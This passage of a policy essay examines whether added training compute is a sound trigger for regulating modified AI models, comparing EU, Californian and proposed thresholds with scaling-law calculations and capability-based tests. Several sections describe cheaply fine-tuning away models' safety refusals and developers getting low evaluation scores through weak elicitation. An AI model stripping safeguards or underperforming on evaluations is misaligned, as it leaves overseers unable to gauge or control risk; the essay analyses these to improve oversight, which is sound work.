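The European one-third test, California's abandoned 25% test and the 15% rule that Pistillo and Villalobos propose all use added compute to judge how much a model has changed. The 15% figure is the easiest to check because they published the calculation behind it.

### Where the 15% comes from

Pistillo and Villalobos wanted to separate ordinary fine-tuning from retraining in disguise. They drew the line at the smallest amount of training that gives a model new general abilities, and used test loss to find it. Test loss measures how badly a model predicts text that it did not see in training, so lower is better. The calculation has three steps:

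1. In the data behind the Chinchilla scaling law, a well-known formula relating loss to model size and training data, the standard deviation of the loss is about 1%.
2. To be 95% sure that a model has really improved, its developer therefore needs to see the loss fall by about 2%.
3. Loss is proportional to compute raised to the power −0.15, so a 2% fall takes 0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144 times the compute, or 14.4% more.

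They round this up to 15%. Fine-tuning beyond that share, in one round or several, would count toward the American threshold. In the tenfold version of Model A, company B adds 22%, so its training would count and the total of 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP would exceed the threshold. They argue that this rule treats equally capable models alike and spares individuals and small organisations, because a fine-tune of this size would cost over $15 million.

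The choice of 2% is already doubtful, because a detectable change may not matter. A developer who tests the same model on the same text before and after fine-tuning can also probably detect a much smaller change, since much of the noise affects both results equally.

### The floor under the loss

The larger problem is in the third step. Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models and fitted this formula to their losses:

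L = E + A / P^0.34 + B / D^0.28

L is the loss, and P and D are parameters and training tokens, as before. A and B are constants (406.4 and 410.7). E, estimated at 1.69, is the loss that even a perfect model would have, because nobody can predict text with certainty. If a developer divides extra compute sensibly between a larger model and more data, the other two terms together shrink roughly as compute to the power −0.15. Pistillo and Villalobos applied this exponent to the whole loss, including E, which doesn't shrink.

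Take a model with a loss of 2.0. Only 0.31 of that is above the floor. A 2% fall in the total means a fall of 0.04, which brings the reducible part down to 0.27. The compute needed is

(0.31 / 0.27)^(1/0.15) ≈ 2.5 times the original,

or 150% more instead of 14.4%.

*Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) reconstructed 240 of the data points from a published chart and found that the original fit was poor, partly because the fitting program had stopped too early. It corrected the floor to 1.82, with exponents of about 0.35 for parameters and 0.37 for data. With these values, the combined exponent for compute is 0.18, and the 2% fall takes about four times the compute.

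For a model with a loss of 2.0, the total loss would fall by these amounts:

| Added compute | Ignoring the floor | Original fit | Corrected fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 2.1% | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| One third | 4.2% | 0.7% | 0.5% |
| 150% | 13% | 2.0% | 1.4% |

So on the criterion that Pistillo and Villalobos chose, even the European third is too small to produce a detectable change.

Even these numbers overstate the gains from fine-tuning, because they assume that the model grows along with its data. Ordinary fine-tuning does not change the number of parameters, so only the data term can fall. For Model A, with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, the corrected fit gives a loss of about 1.92, of which the data term accounts for only 0.03. Company B's extra 3.3 trillion tokens would lower the loss by about 0.1%. An unlimited supply of similar text would lower it by 1.6%, so no amount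 of further training could achieve the 2% reduction.

That last result shouldn't be taken literally, because it extrapolates well beyond the Chinchilla data. Model A is about six times larger than the largest model in that data and used 30 times as many tokens, and *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) finds that the formula's predictions get worse the further it is extrapolated. On the original fit, Model A could reach a 2% fall in loss with about 12 times its original data. Either way, 15% is far too low for a 2% fall.

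### Why loss is the wrong measure anyway

Loss alone doesn't justify a limit of 150%, because it is an average over all kinds of text and can barely change when one skill improves a lot. If mathematics contributes 1% of the total loss, a model that cuts its loss on mathematics by a fifth reduces the total by only 0.2%. Fine-tuning also often aims at something other than predicting typical text. A model can get much better at fixing software while its loss on novels and news articles stays the same or rises.

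The Chinchilla experiment shows that loss is only loosely connected to particular abilities. Hoffmann and colleagues compared Chinchilla, their 70-billion-parameter model, with Gopher, which was four times larger but trained with about the same compute. Chinchilla predicted text better in every category of a large test collection, and it averaged 67.6% on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, against Gopher's 60.0%. But it did worse in four subjects, including college mathematics and formal logic, and the two models produced toxic text about equally often.

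Scaling laws are still useful for planning a pre-training run, but much less useful for judging a modification, which usually has a narrower purpose.

### Large gains from little compute

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, measured modifications by their results. If a modified model trained with C operations performs as well as an unmodified one trained with C′, the "compute-equivalent gain" is C′/C. They calculated this from other researchers' published results, often as a lower bound:

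| Modification | Cost as a share of original training | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|---|
| WebGPT, which learned to use a web browser | about 0.01% | over 13 on one question-answering test |
| Toolformer, which learned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools | about 0.1% | over 20 on facts, mathematics and dates |
| InstructGPT, trained on human examples and preferences | about 0.3% | over 3,900 at following instructions, none on many language tests |
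| Fine-tuning on carefully cleaned science text | about 10% | about 5 in science, over 67 in mathematics |

None of these reaches 15%. The gains are narrow, though, so a gain of 20 on arithmetic doesn't make a model equivalent to one trained with 20 times the compute. Davidson and colleagues warn of this and don't have high confidence in any single estimate. The models were also old, with many easy improvements still to be found. Pistillo and Villalobos cite Davidson and colleagues on how little compute fine-tuning takes, and concede in a footnote that some methods greatly improve performance using 0.1% to 1% of the original compute, but their rule doesn't account for such methods.

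Reasoning training offers a better-documented and more recent case. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek describes training a model called R1-Zero from a base model that had only been through pre-training. It used reinforcement learning alone:

1. The model wrote 16 attempts at each mathematics, coding or logic question.
2. A program checked the final answers, and gave some credit for using the right format.
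3. Training made the attempts that scored above the group's average more likely, and the others less likely.

DeepSeek-R1-Zero's average score on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination rose from 15.6% to 77.9% over 10,400 training steps of 32 questions each. This training took 101,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia H800 chips, about 4% of the 2.66 million that the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives for pre-training the base model.

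The share of operations was probably even smaller. If every attempt had run to the maximum permitted length, generating, scoring and training on them would have taken about 8 × 10^22 FLOP by the design-based formula, or 2.4% of pre-training, though the formula omits some of the extra work that very long texts require. DeepSeek's figures for all the training behind R1, including R1-Zero, add up to 147,000 chip-hours, or 5% of the total, so the outside estimate of about 20% that Erben and colleagues relied on now looks too high.

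Part of the gain came from longer answers, which take more compute to produce, and part may have come from learning to present answers properly. Leaked test questions probably don't explain all of the gain, because R1-Zero also scored 88.1% on a Chinese olympiad held after the base model's training data cutoff.

DeepSeek then made R1 from the same base, alternating reinforcement learning with fine-tuning on written examples. R1 followed instructions far better than R1-Zero (83.3 against 46.6 on one benchmark) and did slightly better on the American examination, but it did worse on the Chinese olympiad, at 78.8%. The training recipe determined which abilities improved, and almost nothing about that can be inferred from the amount of compute.

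At $2 per chip-hour, R1-Zero's training cost about $200,000. Later runs have cost more, but much less than the $15 million that Pistillo and Villalobos had in mind. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026) lists the reinforcement learning for MiniMax-M1, another Chinese model, at $530,000. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) reports $2.6 million for the larger of two models. Of that, 43.5% went to weight updates, 43.8% to generating attempts, and the rest to grading them. A fraction that counted only weight updates would miss more than half of such a project.

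### Fine-tuning for dangerous tasks

Added training doesn't always increase capability this much. Before releasing the weights of gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, OpenAI tried to find out how dangerous a skilled attacker could make it (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*). OpenAI first used reinforcement learning to reward the model for complying with unsafe requests, which reduced refusals to nearly 0% without much loss of general performance. It then trained the model further on biology problems with access to a web browser, and separately on hacking exercises.

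In biology, the effect depended on the test. The released model scored zero on one set of long-form questions because it refused to answer, while the modified model beat the human experts. On finding errors in laboratory protocols, the modified model stayed below the experts even though the researchers had built training data for that skill. It scored one point higher than o3, one of OpenAI's leading closed models at the time, on one internal biology test and lower on the others. The two scored about the same in tests by SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit. In cybersecurity, the modified model scored lower than o3. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's safety advisers concluded that the modified model had not reached the "High" capability level in either field.

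Wallace and colleagues don't publish the compute they used, but they assumed an attacker with a seven-figure dollar budget. *Buy versus Build an LLM* puts the training of gpt-oss at 2.1 million H100 chip-hours. At $2 an hour, $1 million buys 500,000 chip-hours, or 24% of that, and $1.4 million buys a third. Such an attacker could therefore have passed both the 15% and the one-third limits, at least in chip-hours, and still have ended up with a model roughly as capable as an existing one.

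The contrast with R1-Zero plausibly arises because DeepSeek started from a model with no reinforcement learning, while gpt-oss had already been through a great deal. For that reason, Wallace and colleagues expected targeted improvements rather than a large general gain. The result is reassuring about gpt-oss in 2025, but it is weak evidence about newer open models, whose starting point is much higher.

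### Removing safeguards

Training a model to stop refusing takes far less compute. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) reviews several experiments, including one in which researchers undid the safety training of Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B for under $200. They used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. At $2 per chip-hour, $200 buys 100 hours on an A100, which performs about 1.1 × 10^20 FLOP in that time at peak speed. Pre-training a model of this size on 2 trillion tokens takes about 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP, so the modification used at most around 0.013% of the original compute.

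Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, cites an even cheaper case, in which ten examples and less than $0.20 were enough to compromise GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's own fine-tuning service. These models are old, but Gomes also cites a 2025 finding by the UK's AI Security Institute that safeguards could still be removed in a few minutes with a few dozen examples. He concludes that the most dangerous modifications fall below any threshold for a significant change.

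That is right about the one-third test, but the Commission could still find a significant change in systemic risk, however much compute was used. However, someone who deliberately removes safeguards is unlikely to notify the Commission.

### New abilities or old ones?

Removing a model's refusals gives users access to what it could already do, without adding knowledge. Researchers disagree about how far the same is true of reasoning training, and the answer affects who can assess the risks. The original developer can look for existing abilities before release, but only whoever modifies the model can look for new ones created by fine-tuning.

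Much of the argument relies on pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school mathematics problems that a small model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, got wrong before reinforcement learning and right afterwards. Before reinforcement learning, the model solved only 23.5% of them with one attempt, but all 29 within 64 attempts. Training had apparently made the model choose good solutions more reliably without teaching it any new ones. The study also found that short training mostly improved the format of answers, and that longer training added a modest real gain in reasoning.

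*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) also gives a theoretical argument for this view. Reinforcement learning of this kind learns from successful attempts, so if a model never succeeds, there is nothing to reinforce. But the argument rules out improvement only for models that never succeed. A model that succeeds once in a million attempts is useless in practice, yet it has successes to reinforce, and training on easier problems might raise its chances on harder ones.

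Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, found evidence for both sides in chess, where a program can check every move. They pre-trained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games, fine-tuned them on written-out lines of play, and then used reinforcement learning on puzzles, rewarding a model only if it got every move in the solution right. Reinforcement learning consistently raised the share of puzzles solved at the first attempt. For all but the smallest models in this comparison, it barely changed the share solved within 16 attempts, which fits the view that it mainly sharpens abilities a model already has. On hard puzzles, however, it also made correct moves that had been almost absent more common, along with some wrong ones.

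The evidence favours the "revealing" view for short training on easy problems, and is more mixed for long training on hard ones. The distinction matters less for regulation than it seems. Suppose a task has ten steps and a model gets each one right 23.5% of the time. It will complete the task about once in two million attempts. If training raises the rate to 95% per step, it will succeed 60% of the time. Even if the ability was already there, nobody could have used it before the training. Making many attempts helps only if the user can recognise a correct answer with little effort, which is often possible in mathematics but often not in a laboratory.

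What the base model has learned still limits what fine-tuning can add. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes a study in which developers filtered text about biological hazards out of the pre-training data. The resulting model was over ten times more resistant to learning hazardous biological abilities through fine-tuning than models protected by post-training methods. Wallace and colleagues saw no clear effect from OpenAI's milder measure, which only halved some of the biology data. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) finds that the best scores models achieve after post-training rise consistently with pre-training compute, although base models' scores often don't. The original model's compute is therefore a reasonable guide to what the model could become. That supports using it as a first filter,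 but not measuring a modification against a share of it.

### Choosing a fraction

The cases differ so much that neither limit sorts them sensibly:

| Modification | Added compute as a share of the original | Effect | Over 15%? | Over a third? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undoing Llama 2-Chat's safety training | about 0.01% | The model complies with harmful requests | No | No |
| Toolformer | about 0.1% | Beats a model with 20 times the compute on some tests | No | No |
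| R1-Zero | about 4% (chip-hours) | From 15.6% to 77.9% on a mathematics examination | No | No |
| Company B's extra text for Model A | 22% | Loss falls by about 0.1%, on the corrected fit | Yes | No |
| Cursor's Composer 2 | about 300% | A large gain on Cursor's own test, possibly almost none on another | Yes | Yes |

Lowering the limit would not help much. It would have to be below 4% to include R1-Zero and around 0.01% to include the removal of safeguards. At that level it would also cover very many harmless projects. Pistillo and Villalobos counted more than 80,000 modified versions of Llama on one website at the end of 2024, which is why they wanted a high limit.

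The chess experiments suggest another reason why no percentage will work. Shen and colleagues found that, until gains level off, each tenfold increase in reinforcement-learning compute adds about the same number of points. Going from 0.15% of the original compute to 1.5% would add as much as going from 1.5% to 15%. Most of the improvement could therefore come well before the limit, and the next 15% would add very little. The gain from each tenfold increase also depended on how long the model had pre-trained, so the same percentage would add more to a better base model. The models were tiny, with at most 6.5 × 10^19 FLOP of pre-training, about 150,000 times less than the EU's upper threshold. But a smaller test with a mathematics model showed the same dependence on pre-training, and the pattern fits the difference between R1-Zero and gpt-oss.

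A fraction can still serve a more modest purpose, such as deciding when a modifier should document its new data. That purpose doesn't depend on how much the model's abilities have changed, so the exact figure can be chosen for convenience. A large addition of training compute is a good reason to test a model again for systemic risk, but a small addition is no evidence that the risk has stayed the same.

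## How capability-based triggers would decide the same cases

A regulator could test what a model can do instead of inferring it from training compute. A capability-based trigger attaches duties according to the results. The regulator can use such tests to decide whether a modified model is advanced or dangerous enough to need extra oversight or, as a separate question, whether it differs enough from its base model for the law to treat it as new.

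The answers often differ. A modifier who ruins a model's mathematical ability has changed it a lot without making it more dangerous. A lightly tuned copy of the world's best model barely differs from its base but is as advanced as any model on the market.

### The EU's standard is already about capability

Under the EU's AI Act, compute is only evidence that a model belongs in the upper tier. The legal standard is "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models. Training compute above 10^25 FLOP creates a presumption that a model has them. The European Commission expects the standard to rise as the best models improve, so a model could meet it one year and fall short the next with the same weights.

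The standard also applies below the compute threshold. In the Commission's view, a provider has systemic-risk duties as soon as its model has high-impact capabilities. But the duty to notify the Commission still depends on compute. If a distilled model matched the most capable models after 2 × 10^24 FLOP of training, its provider would have all the systemic-risk duties except notification.

It is also unclear how a provider would know whether its model meets a capability-based trigger. The Act calls for "indicators and benchmarks", which the Commission can specify through delegated acts, a form of secondary legislation. That work doesn't seem urgent. According to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), an internal note from February listed a review of the compute threshold as a priority for the year, while the Commission had de-prioritised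 the criteria for systemic risk.

One candidate method comes from the Joint Research Centre's collection of external studies. *A proposal to identify high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models* (Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren, 2025) combines results from existing benchmarks using principal component analysis. Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, so the analysis can reduce a large table of scores to one or a few numbers that preserve most of the differences between models. A regulator could then see how close a model is to the leading ones. Hobbhahn and colleagues want a multidisciplinary expert group to oversee the choice of benchmarks, an update every six months, and measures to stop companies from deliberately lowering their models' scores.

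A general score like this suits the legal standard, which depends on whether a model is among the most advanced. It would be much worse at finding a mediocre model with one dangerous skill, because that skill would barely affect the score.

### Rebuttal and designation

A provider whose model passes 10^25 FLOP can argue that the model lacks high-impact capabilities. It should submit benchmark results or, if training isn't finished, forecasts of them. The Commission also strongly advises providers to describe the model's size, architecture, training data and expected use of tools. It then decides whether the arguments "manifestly" call into question the presumption that the model has high-impact capabilities. Before rejecting them, it must send the provider a draft decision and hear its reply.

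The Commission classifies a model with high-impact capabilities as carrying systemic risk even if the model refuses dangerous requests. The refusals count only as part of how the provider reduces that risk. This seems right, since a few hundred dollars of fine-tuning has removed refusals from an open model.

The Commission can also designate models that the compute threshold misses. *Annex XIII* of the EU AI Act lists what it must consider, including the number of parameters, the quality or size of the dataset, the training compute, the types of input and output, benchmark results and the number of users. So even a designation based on a model's capabilities takes account of the model's size, data and training compute. The provider's duties start when the Commission informs it of the decision. After six months, the provider can ask for a reassessment if it has new reasons.

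### California's frozen comparison

The first version of SB 1047, from February 2024, had a different capability standard. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, as well as any model trained with enough compute that its developer could reasonably expect it to perform as well as a model trained with more than 10^26 operations in 2024. The comparison would have used common benchmarks of general performance. Legislators removed the clause in June.

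The clause fixed the standard at the 2024 level, whereas the EU's standard changes over time. Developers learn to get the same performance from less compute, so a fixed standard covers more models every year. If the compute needed fell by two-thirds each year, performance that took 10^26 operations in 2024 would take 1.1 × 10^25 in 2026 and 3.7 × 10^24 in 2027. The law would then cover much smaller companies, although its sponsors had presented it as aimed at the largest ones.

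A moving standard can keep the number of regulated companies roughly constant. The chairs of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code of practice for complying with the AI Act, assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would have systemic-risk duties. They warned that the fixed compute threshold could cover hundreds of models within a few years, and asked the Commission to explore capability-based thresholds.

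The moving standard is easier to defend for general ability, because regulators have limited staff and the newest models are the least understood. It is a bad fit for specific dangers. A model that can guide a novice through making a biological weapon doesn't become safer when a better model comes out. Society may have better defences by then, but somebody would have to check that. A law could use a moving standard for general ability and fixed standards for a few dangerous abilities.

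SB 1047's clause had one practical advantage: developers could apply it before training, because it depended on what they could reasonably expect. The comparison was awkward, though, because probably no model above 10^26 operations existed when the bill was introduced, so developers would have had to estimate how well a hypothetical model would do.

### Measuring how far a model has moved

The second question is closer to the Commission's standard of significant change for downstream modifiers, though the Commission tells modifiers to judge that change by compute. *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025), another study from the Joint Research Centre's collection, proposes measuring the change in behaviour directly. It doesn't set a threshold, which it treats as a policy choice, or try to determine when a modification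 creates systemic risk.

Their preferred method compares capability profiles. A profile gives a model's level in each of four domains, which come from Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation*:

- attention and search
- comprehension and compositional expression
- conceptualisation, learning and abstraction
- quantitative and logical reasoning

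Burden and colleagues started with 14 cognitive abilities and cut the list to four to reduce the work of testing. Evaluators rate how demanding each test question is for each ability. A model's level reflects how difficult the questions can get before it starts to fail. The resulting profile depends less on the choice of benchmark than an ordinary percentage score does.

There are several ways to turn two profiles into one distance. The L1 distance adds up the sizes of the changes in all domains, whether increases or decreases. The maximum difference, also called L∞, uses only the largest change. Pacchiardi and colleagues recommend L1 because it counts every domain, and because successive changes add up as long as they don't reverse each other.

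Suppose a regulator sets the threshold at 0.5. Company B raises a model's reasoning level by 0.3, and company C then modifies B's version. Each modification is 0.3 away from the version its maker started with, so neither reaches the threshold by itself. The distance from the original model depends on what C did:

| C's modification | L1 distance from the original | Maximum difference from the original |
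|---|---|---|
| Raises reasoning by another 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Raises comprehension by 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Lowers reasoning by 0.3 | 0 | 0 |

With L1, the two modifications together exceed 0.5 in the first two rows. The maximum difference does not exceed 0.5 in the second row, because the changes are in different domains. In the third row the changes cancel out, so the final model counts as unchanged even if both companies trained it heavily. A running total of compute would count all of that training. A measured change of zero is the better result if the final model behaves like the original, but two models with the same profile can differ in their individual answers or in which requests they refuse.

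Because the L1 distance is the same whether levels rise or fall, a damaged model can also count as new. If somebody compresses a model carelessly and each of its four levels falls by 0.15, the distance is 0.6 and the model counts as new. That may be useful to document, since customers would want to know about it, but it is no reason to impose systemic-risk duties.

Measurement error is a more serious problem for the sum. If each level has a standard error of 0.1 and the errors are independent, testing the same unmodified model twice would give an average L1 distance of about 0.45, and the result would exceed 0.5 more than a third of the time. Pacchiardi and colleagues acknowledge that a threshold must allow for randomness. In this example, the regulator would need far more precise tests or a much higher threshold, which would miss the two modifications in the table.

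### Comparing individual answers

Two models can get the same score while making different mistakes. To detect this, Pacchiardi and colleagues describe a measure called CAPA, for chance-adjusted probability agreement, which other researchers developed. It works as follows:

1. Evaluators give both models the same multiple-choice questions and record the probability that each model assigns to every option.
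2. For each question, they multiply the two models' probabilities for each option and add up the products. The average over all questions is the observed agreement, c_obs.
3. They calculate the agreement they would expect from two independent models that are right equally often, c_exp.
4. The result is (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp).

A CAPA of 1 means the models always make the same choice with complete confidence, and 0 means they agree no more than independent models would. Suppose two models are each right on 80% of four-option questions and always put all their probability on one option. Independent models would agree on about 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 × 1/3 ≈ 65% of the questions. If these two agree on 90%, CAPA is (0.90 − 0.65) / (1 − 0.65) ≈ 0.71, even if their capability profiles are identical.

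CAPA can focus on a single field, such as virology, so it can detect changes that a broad profile would miss. Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest it for regulators who care about narrow changes, but they prefer profiles for general-purpose models because CAPA would need an enormous set of questions to cover everything such a model does.

However, the method could miss the removal of a model's refusals, which is one of the most worrying changes a fine-tune can make. Pacchiardi and colleagues recommend counting only the probability that a model gives to the listed options. If a model was about to refuse a question on pathogens, this step discards most of the evidence of that refusal, so removing the refusals could leave CAPA nearly unchanged. Capability profiles have a similar weakness because they measure what a model can do, not what it tends to do. Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest adding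 a profile of the model's tendencies but leave that to future work.

### Testing the shortcut

Direct measurement takes effort, so Pacchiardi and colleagues also consider proxy measures, such as the cost of a modification, its compute, the amount and variety of data, or the number of parameters it changed. The Commission's one-third test is a proxy of this kind. They argue that nobody can tell how well a proxy works without experiments, and propose a procedure for each method of modification:

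1. Choose the proxies that describe the method.
2. Vary them systematically on several models.
3. Measure how far each model's capability profile moves.
4. If a proxy predicts the movement well enough, convert the threshold for profiles into a threshold for the proxy.

Pacchiardi and colleagues give quantisation, which stores a model's weights with fewer bits, as one example. Researchers would compress several models to 8, 6 and 4 bits and measure the change each time. A compute test is of limited use here because quantisation can alter a model's behaviour, but Pacchiardi and colleagues consider compute irrelevant as a measure of how strong the change is.

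The procedure would probably produce a different limit for each method, because LoRA uses fewer computing resources than full fine-tuning and removing a skill is much easier than adding one. A single fraction such as a third can't reflect these differences. Separate limits would be more accurate but harder to apply to projects that mix methods, as most serious ones do. The researchers hope regulators can start with the few methods that account for most modified models.

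Pacchiardi and colleagues also ask when a provider's own update becomes a new model. The Commission has since chosen to treat all of a provider's later work as part of the same model, so that question no longer needs an answer. The researchers' method could still help with downstream modifiers.

### The earlier cases

The two kinds of test would decide the cases from earlier sections roughly like this:

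| Case | EU compute rules | Advanced or dangerous enough? | Different enough from its base? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company B trains Model A with 22% more compute | Nobody has systemic-risk duties | Probably not among the most advanced | Hardly, if B used general text; possibly, if it used reinforcement learning |
| A $200 fine-tune removes an open model's refusals | Far below one third | As dangerous as the base was with its refusals removed | Hardly, judging by a capability profile |
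| A student model distilled with 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP | Below 10^25 | Depends on its own results | It has no base model |
| Two models with 6 × 10^24 FLOP each, merged | Presumed to carry systemic risk, with no clear provider | Depends on its own results | May differ from one original and not the other |
| A chain of small modifications | Can stay below one third at every step | Yes, once the results cross the line | Yes compared with the original, no compared with the previous version |

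Capability tests work best on the first case. If B trains Model A on general text for another 2 × 10^24 FLOP, the model gets barely better at predicting text, and both kinds of test would probably find nothing important. The gap in the compute rules is then harmless. But B could spend the same compute on reinforcement learning, which greatly improved R1-Zero's mathematics with a much smaller share of the original compute. Tests of reasoning should clearly detect a gain like that. The one-third test gives the same answer either way, because B uses the same compute.

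For the fine-tune that removes refusals, the answer depends on how evaluators tested the base model. In OpenAI's experiment with gpt-oss, the modified model beat human experts on biology questions that the released model had refused to answer. Part of this apparently enormous gain would have disappeared if evaluators had compared the modified model with a version of the original that didn't refuse, and the rest would have come from the extra biology training and web access. That comparison is better for deciding who is responsible, because the original developer can test before release and find abilities that refusals merely hide, while the person who removes the refusals is unlikely to run any tests.

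A fine-tune that adds a dangerous skill using little compute is a harder case. The four domains don't include biology or hacking, so a model could learn a lot about either without changing its profile much. A test designed for that danger could detect the skill, if someone had a reason to run it.

Distillation becomes simpler because the regulator no longer has to decide how much of the teacher's compute to count. A student that starts from random weights is a new model, so only the first question matters, and the regulator can answer it from the student's own results. Measuring the student's distance from its teacher would be a mistake, because the better a company copied somebody else's model, the more the copy would look like a mere version of the original.

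Tests also help with the merged model. If averaging the weights made it worse than both originals, its poor benchmark results would be a strong reason to reject the presumption of systemic risk. Deciding whether it is a new model is harder, because it might be 0.4 from one original and 0.6 from the other. With a threshold of 0.5, it would count as new only when compared with the second. Using the closer original seems sensible, because its documentation would describe the merged model best.

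For a chain of small modifications, the result depends on the baseline, as it does with compute. If each company compares its version with the previous one, changes of 0.3 can continue indefinitely without anyone crossing the threshold. If each compares its version with the first model, some company eventually crosses the threshold with a small change. The first question needs no baseline because its line is absolute, but it too could make a company responsible for a very capable model to which it added almost nothing.

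### Weak tests and unwilling testers

Under a capability-based trigger, companies usually want low scores. A provider that contests the EU's presumption needs to show that its model isn't among the most capable, and a modifier would like to show that the model hasn't changed much. A developer can get a low score without cheating by using poor instructions, giving the model few tools or stopping each attempt early.

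Elicitation is the work of bringing out a model's full abilities. The EU's code requires signatories to use at least state-of-the-art methods, which can include fine-tuning, better tools and more compute per answer. Their elicitation must also match what a realistic attacker could do. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares this requirement with what eight AI companies reported. Some had varied the compute per answer, for example by allowing flexible text lengths in hacking tests or counting a success if any of five attempts worked.

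That last choice can determine whether a model crosses a threshold. If a model solves a task 30% of the time, its chance of succeeding at least once in five independent attempts is 1 − 0.7^5 ≈ 83%. A threshold of 50% would therefore exclude the model if the regulator used the single-attempt rate, but include it if the regulator used the five-attempt rate. The testing software also matters. Cursor's and Moonshot's scores for Kimi K2.5 on the same software benchmark differ by about 8 points, nearly as much as the improvement that Cursor measured for Composer 2.

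Good tests are also expensive. The code suggests at least 20 business days for most systemic risks and evaluation methods, along with qualified staff and access to a version of the model with the fewest safeguards. A company that spends $30 million on fine-tuning can afford this, but someone who spends $200 can't. According to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026), the Commission can evaluate some models itself, including before release. It can hardly test every derivative, though.

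The hardest problem to fix is timing. A developer can estimate compute before training but can measure the model's capabilities only afterwards. Even then, according to Recital 111 of the EU AI Act, the full range of those capabilities may become clearer only once the model is on the market. Capability forecasts help with large pre-training runs but less with modifications. Pacchiardi and colleagues doubt that anyone will soon be able to predict an upper limit on how much a given amount of fine-tuning could change a model. If developers need to know before training whether the law will cover them, compute is by far the better trigger.

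### Models derived from ones already tested

The EU's code shows how capability tests can work without being repeated in full for each version, because it has a detailed rule for when a provider must test again. The code applies to signatories whose models carry systemic risk, so it doesn't help decide whether a small modifier is a provider.

Providers first choose trigger points for quick tests, which may be automated. They can base these on factors such as elapsed time, training compute, stage of development or new access to tools. They must do a full assessment before release, and again whenever they have reason to think that their case for the model's safety no longer holds, for example because further post-training has materially changed what the model can do. If they made the change deliberately, they must finish the new assessment before releasing the changed model. For their most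 capable models, they must also send the EU's AI Office an updated report at least every six months, with some exceptions, such as when the model's abilities, tendencies and access to tools haven't changed.

A provider can do less if its new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. For each type of risk, the new model must meet three conditions:

- The provider doesn't foresee any materially different way for it to cause serious harm.
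- It scores no higher than the reference model on quick benchmarks of general ability and of abilities relevant to that risk. The provider may disregard small increases that don't materially raise the risk.
- The provider knows of no other difference that would materially increase the risk.

A model that qualifies doesn't need tests by independent outside evaluators. If the reference model later loses its status, the provider has six months to find another one or complete the tests it skipped.

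This is a better test for danger than the distance between profiles. It counts only increases, so a model that got worse isn't penalised, and it includes hazards that the four general domains leave out. It also seems to handle chains of small changes well. A reference model must have completed the full assessment, unless it was released before the code came out in July 2025. The code describes similarly safe models as having skipped or reduced parts of that assessment, which suggests they can't serve as references. The provider would then have to keep comparing new versions with the last one it had fully assessed, so small increases couldn't pile up unnoticed.

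Companies that modify other people's models would struggle to use this exception. A provider needs detailed knowledge of the reference model. The code assumes that a provider has this knowledge of its own models, and of another company's model if it has everything it would need to assess that model fully. Published weights are necessary for that but may not be enough. Cursor, for example, could run any test on Kimi K2.5 but might know too little about Moonshot's training data.

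The code leaves the exact trigger points to each company's safety framework. METR (2025), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, published a sample framework for a hypothetical developer, with separate sections on the timing of assessments and on similarly safe models. California's law likewise lets large developers decide which modifications are substantial.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024 gives an example of a numerical rule. The company committed to a full assessment of any model that was "notably more capable" than the last one it had fully assessed, which it defined as at least a fourfold increase in effective compute (compute adjusted for better training methods). It also committed to a full assessment after six months' worth of fine-tuning and other improvements had accumulated. The time limit is useful because it covers a series of small improvements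 even if nobody can reliably measure any one of them. But a company can change its own policy, and it also decides whether an increase is fourfold.

### Compute as the filter, tests as the decision

A law that applied only to models with both high compute and high capability would always miss dangerous models trained with little compute. If either were enough, every modifier would have to test its model to find out whether the law applied. A law could avoid most of that testing by using compute to decide who must run tests and the results to decide who has duties.

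For original developers, the EU's system already resembles a capability-based trigger. A model trained with compute above the threshold is presumed to have high-impact capabilities, developers can use benchmark results to rebut that presumption, and the Commission can designate models that the threshold misses. There is no similar process for modifiers. Their status depends provisionally on the one-third test, and those below it have no clear duty to measure anything.

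The AI Act's rules for high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, offer a possible way to fill that gap. Under those rules, a change isn't a "substantial modification" if the provider foresaw it and covered it in the original assessment. Pacchiardi and colleagues consider whether this exemption could apply to general-purpose models, but they don't think current techniques can predict what a change will do.

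They are right that nobody can offer a guarantee. But a developer can still try the kinds of modification it expects and report how far it went. OpenAI did roughly this with gpt-oss, although it didn't publish the compute it used. A rule based on that practice could have three steps:

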